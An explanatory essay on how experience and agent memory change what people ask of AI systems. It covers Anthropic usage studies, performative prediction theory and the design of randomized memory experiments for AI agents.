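Evidence that people change how they use AI as they gain experience comes mainly from Anthropic. Its *Economic Index report* (Anthropic, March 2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with more recent users, using conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and the longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow task, and about 4 after also adjusting for the model, type of use and country.

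The early users were also 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for their jobs, and the schooling needed to understand a user's prompt rose by almost a year for each additional year since sign-up. Adjusting for the task removes part of the effect of experience if experience led people to bring different work, but if the early users always brought such work, it removes a difference that experience did not cause.

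Anthropic considers three explanations for the gap:

- **Learning:** people get better at using Claude with practice.
- **Early adoption:** people who signed up early were more technical from the start.
- **Survivorship:** people who got poor results left, so the sample includes only those who stayed.

Survivorship alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 70% of their conversations, the other half succeed in 50%, and nobody improves. New users average 60%. If 90% of the more successful half and 30% of the less successful half are still active six months later, the remaining users average 65%.

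Some evidence suggests that people who struggle give up more easily. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19%, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Repeated failures could lead people to leave the service, though abandoning a session is not the same as leaving.

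A single week of data cannot separate these explanations. Like a snapshot of agents of different ages, it mixes the effect of experience with differences between early and late starters, and it omits people who left. Checking the first-month results of the people who stayed would help, because if they already succeeded 65% of the time, practice did not cause the gap. Following people for longer would show whether they improve, but Claude and its users' tasks would also change, which brings back the age-period-cohort problem. The next Economic Index report (Anthropic, June 2026) uses time since sign-up as a proxy for enthusiasm because it separates early from later adopters.

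Experienced users also supervise agents differently. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes another Anthropic study, in which new users of Claude Code let it act without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The share of steps at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. An operator who counts interruptions as failures could mistake this change of habit for a decline in the agent's performance.

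These figures measure how long people have used Claude, not how much an agent has stored about them. They make it plausible that customers change what they request and how they supervise an agent the longer they use it, but they are not evidence that memory causes the change. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group and may have been more trusting from the start.

### The general feedback problem

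Machine learning researchers study this kind of feedback as performative prediction, a term introduced in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020). For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge them a higher interest rate, which can make default more likely. If the bank ignores this feedback, it may see only an unexplained shift in its data. The usual response is to retrain the model, which can change people's behaviour again.

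Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe the feedback with a distribution map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the data that a model with parameters $\theta$ will meet once people have responded to it. The expected loss of one model on the data that another brings about is

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta'))$$

A direct effect changes only the first $\theta$, while a total effect changes both. A model is "performatively stable" if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it brings about. It is "performatively optimal" if its loss on the data it brings about is lower than any other model's loss on the data that other model brings about.

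A memory can be stable without being optimal. In the version of the example where memory raises success on hard tasks to 80%, agents with memory attract requests on which the memory beats an empty one by 2 percentage points, so paired runs on current requests would always favour keeping it. Yet agents without memory succeed more often on the requests they attract than agents with memory do on theirs.

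The time people take to respond also matters. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may settle within hours of a change in navigation advice, while loan applicants may take years to adapt to a bank's model. Some researchers therefore let the next distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the model. Suppose customers whose agents lose their memory reduce their share of hard tasks from 40% to 20%, by 2 points a week. In the first example, the difference in success between the two groups would be 0.4 points after one week, 2 points after five and the full 4 points after ten, so a short trial would mostly measure the direct effect.

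This theory only partly fits agents with memory. In the standard setup, the developer chooses each new model, but an agent's memory changes with the requests it receives. Real data on how people respond is also scarce. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that built a distribution map by deploying a series of models and recording the data that followed. Experiments usually assume a rule for how people react.

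### Letting chance decide which agents keep their memory

Randomly assigning customers to agents that keep or lose their memory can measure the total effect, including the customers' response. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a small-scale version of this experiment in *Tailored to you*. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot that had a summary of their earlier conversations, a profile from a survey, or no personal information. Participants rated the chatbot as closer, more competent and more useful over time, at about the same rate in every group. If researchers had studied only the memory group, they could have attributed to memory changes that came from repeated use.

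Memory may have changed what people said. The number of personal disclosures per conversation rose by about 0.16 a day without memory and 0.25 with it. The evidence is weak because the analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of outcomes tested. The researchers also assigned each day's topic, so participants could not respond to memory by bringing harder problems.

A memory experiment can easily change something other than memory. In one study, the memory group reported taking less of the chatbot's advice on the first day, before there was anything to remember. Akbulut and colleagues suggest the cause may be their instructions on personalising replies, which the group without personal information did not have. An operator should give both groups the same prompts and change only the memory.

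Customers who know about the lottery may also change what they submit. METR had developers choose their tasks, then randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish tasks when AI was not allowed. METR concluded that its estimate of AI's benefit was probably too low.

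Assigning each customer to one group for the whole trial makes it harder to hold back particular requests. It may also lead more customers to drop out of the trial, a risk METR warns about in a similar design for developers. Dropout did not differ significantly between groups in the five-day study, but a business that relies on its agent's memory has a stronger reason to drop out.

The operator should therefore count results for every customer who entered the lottery. Suppose each group starts with 100 customers who send ten requests a week. In the group whose agents keep their memory, 95 customers stay and 87% of their requests succeed. In the group whose agents lose it, 75 stay and 91% succeed. The success rate is higher without memory, but agents with memory complete about 8.3 tasks a week per original customer, compared with 6.8 without it.

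The operator can separate memory's direct effect from its effect through requests by rerunning both groups' requests in a sandbox, with and without memory. For agents that lose their memory, this requires a second store that records their work but that they cannot read in live service. The operator can also test whether trust explains the change in requests by adding a group whose agents use their notes but never mention earlier conversations. If those customers bring fewer hard tasks than customers whose agents openly refer to the past, visible signs of memory are part of the reason requests changed.
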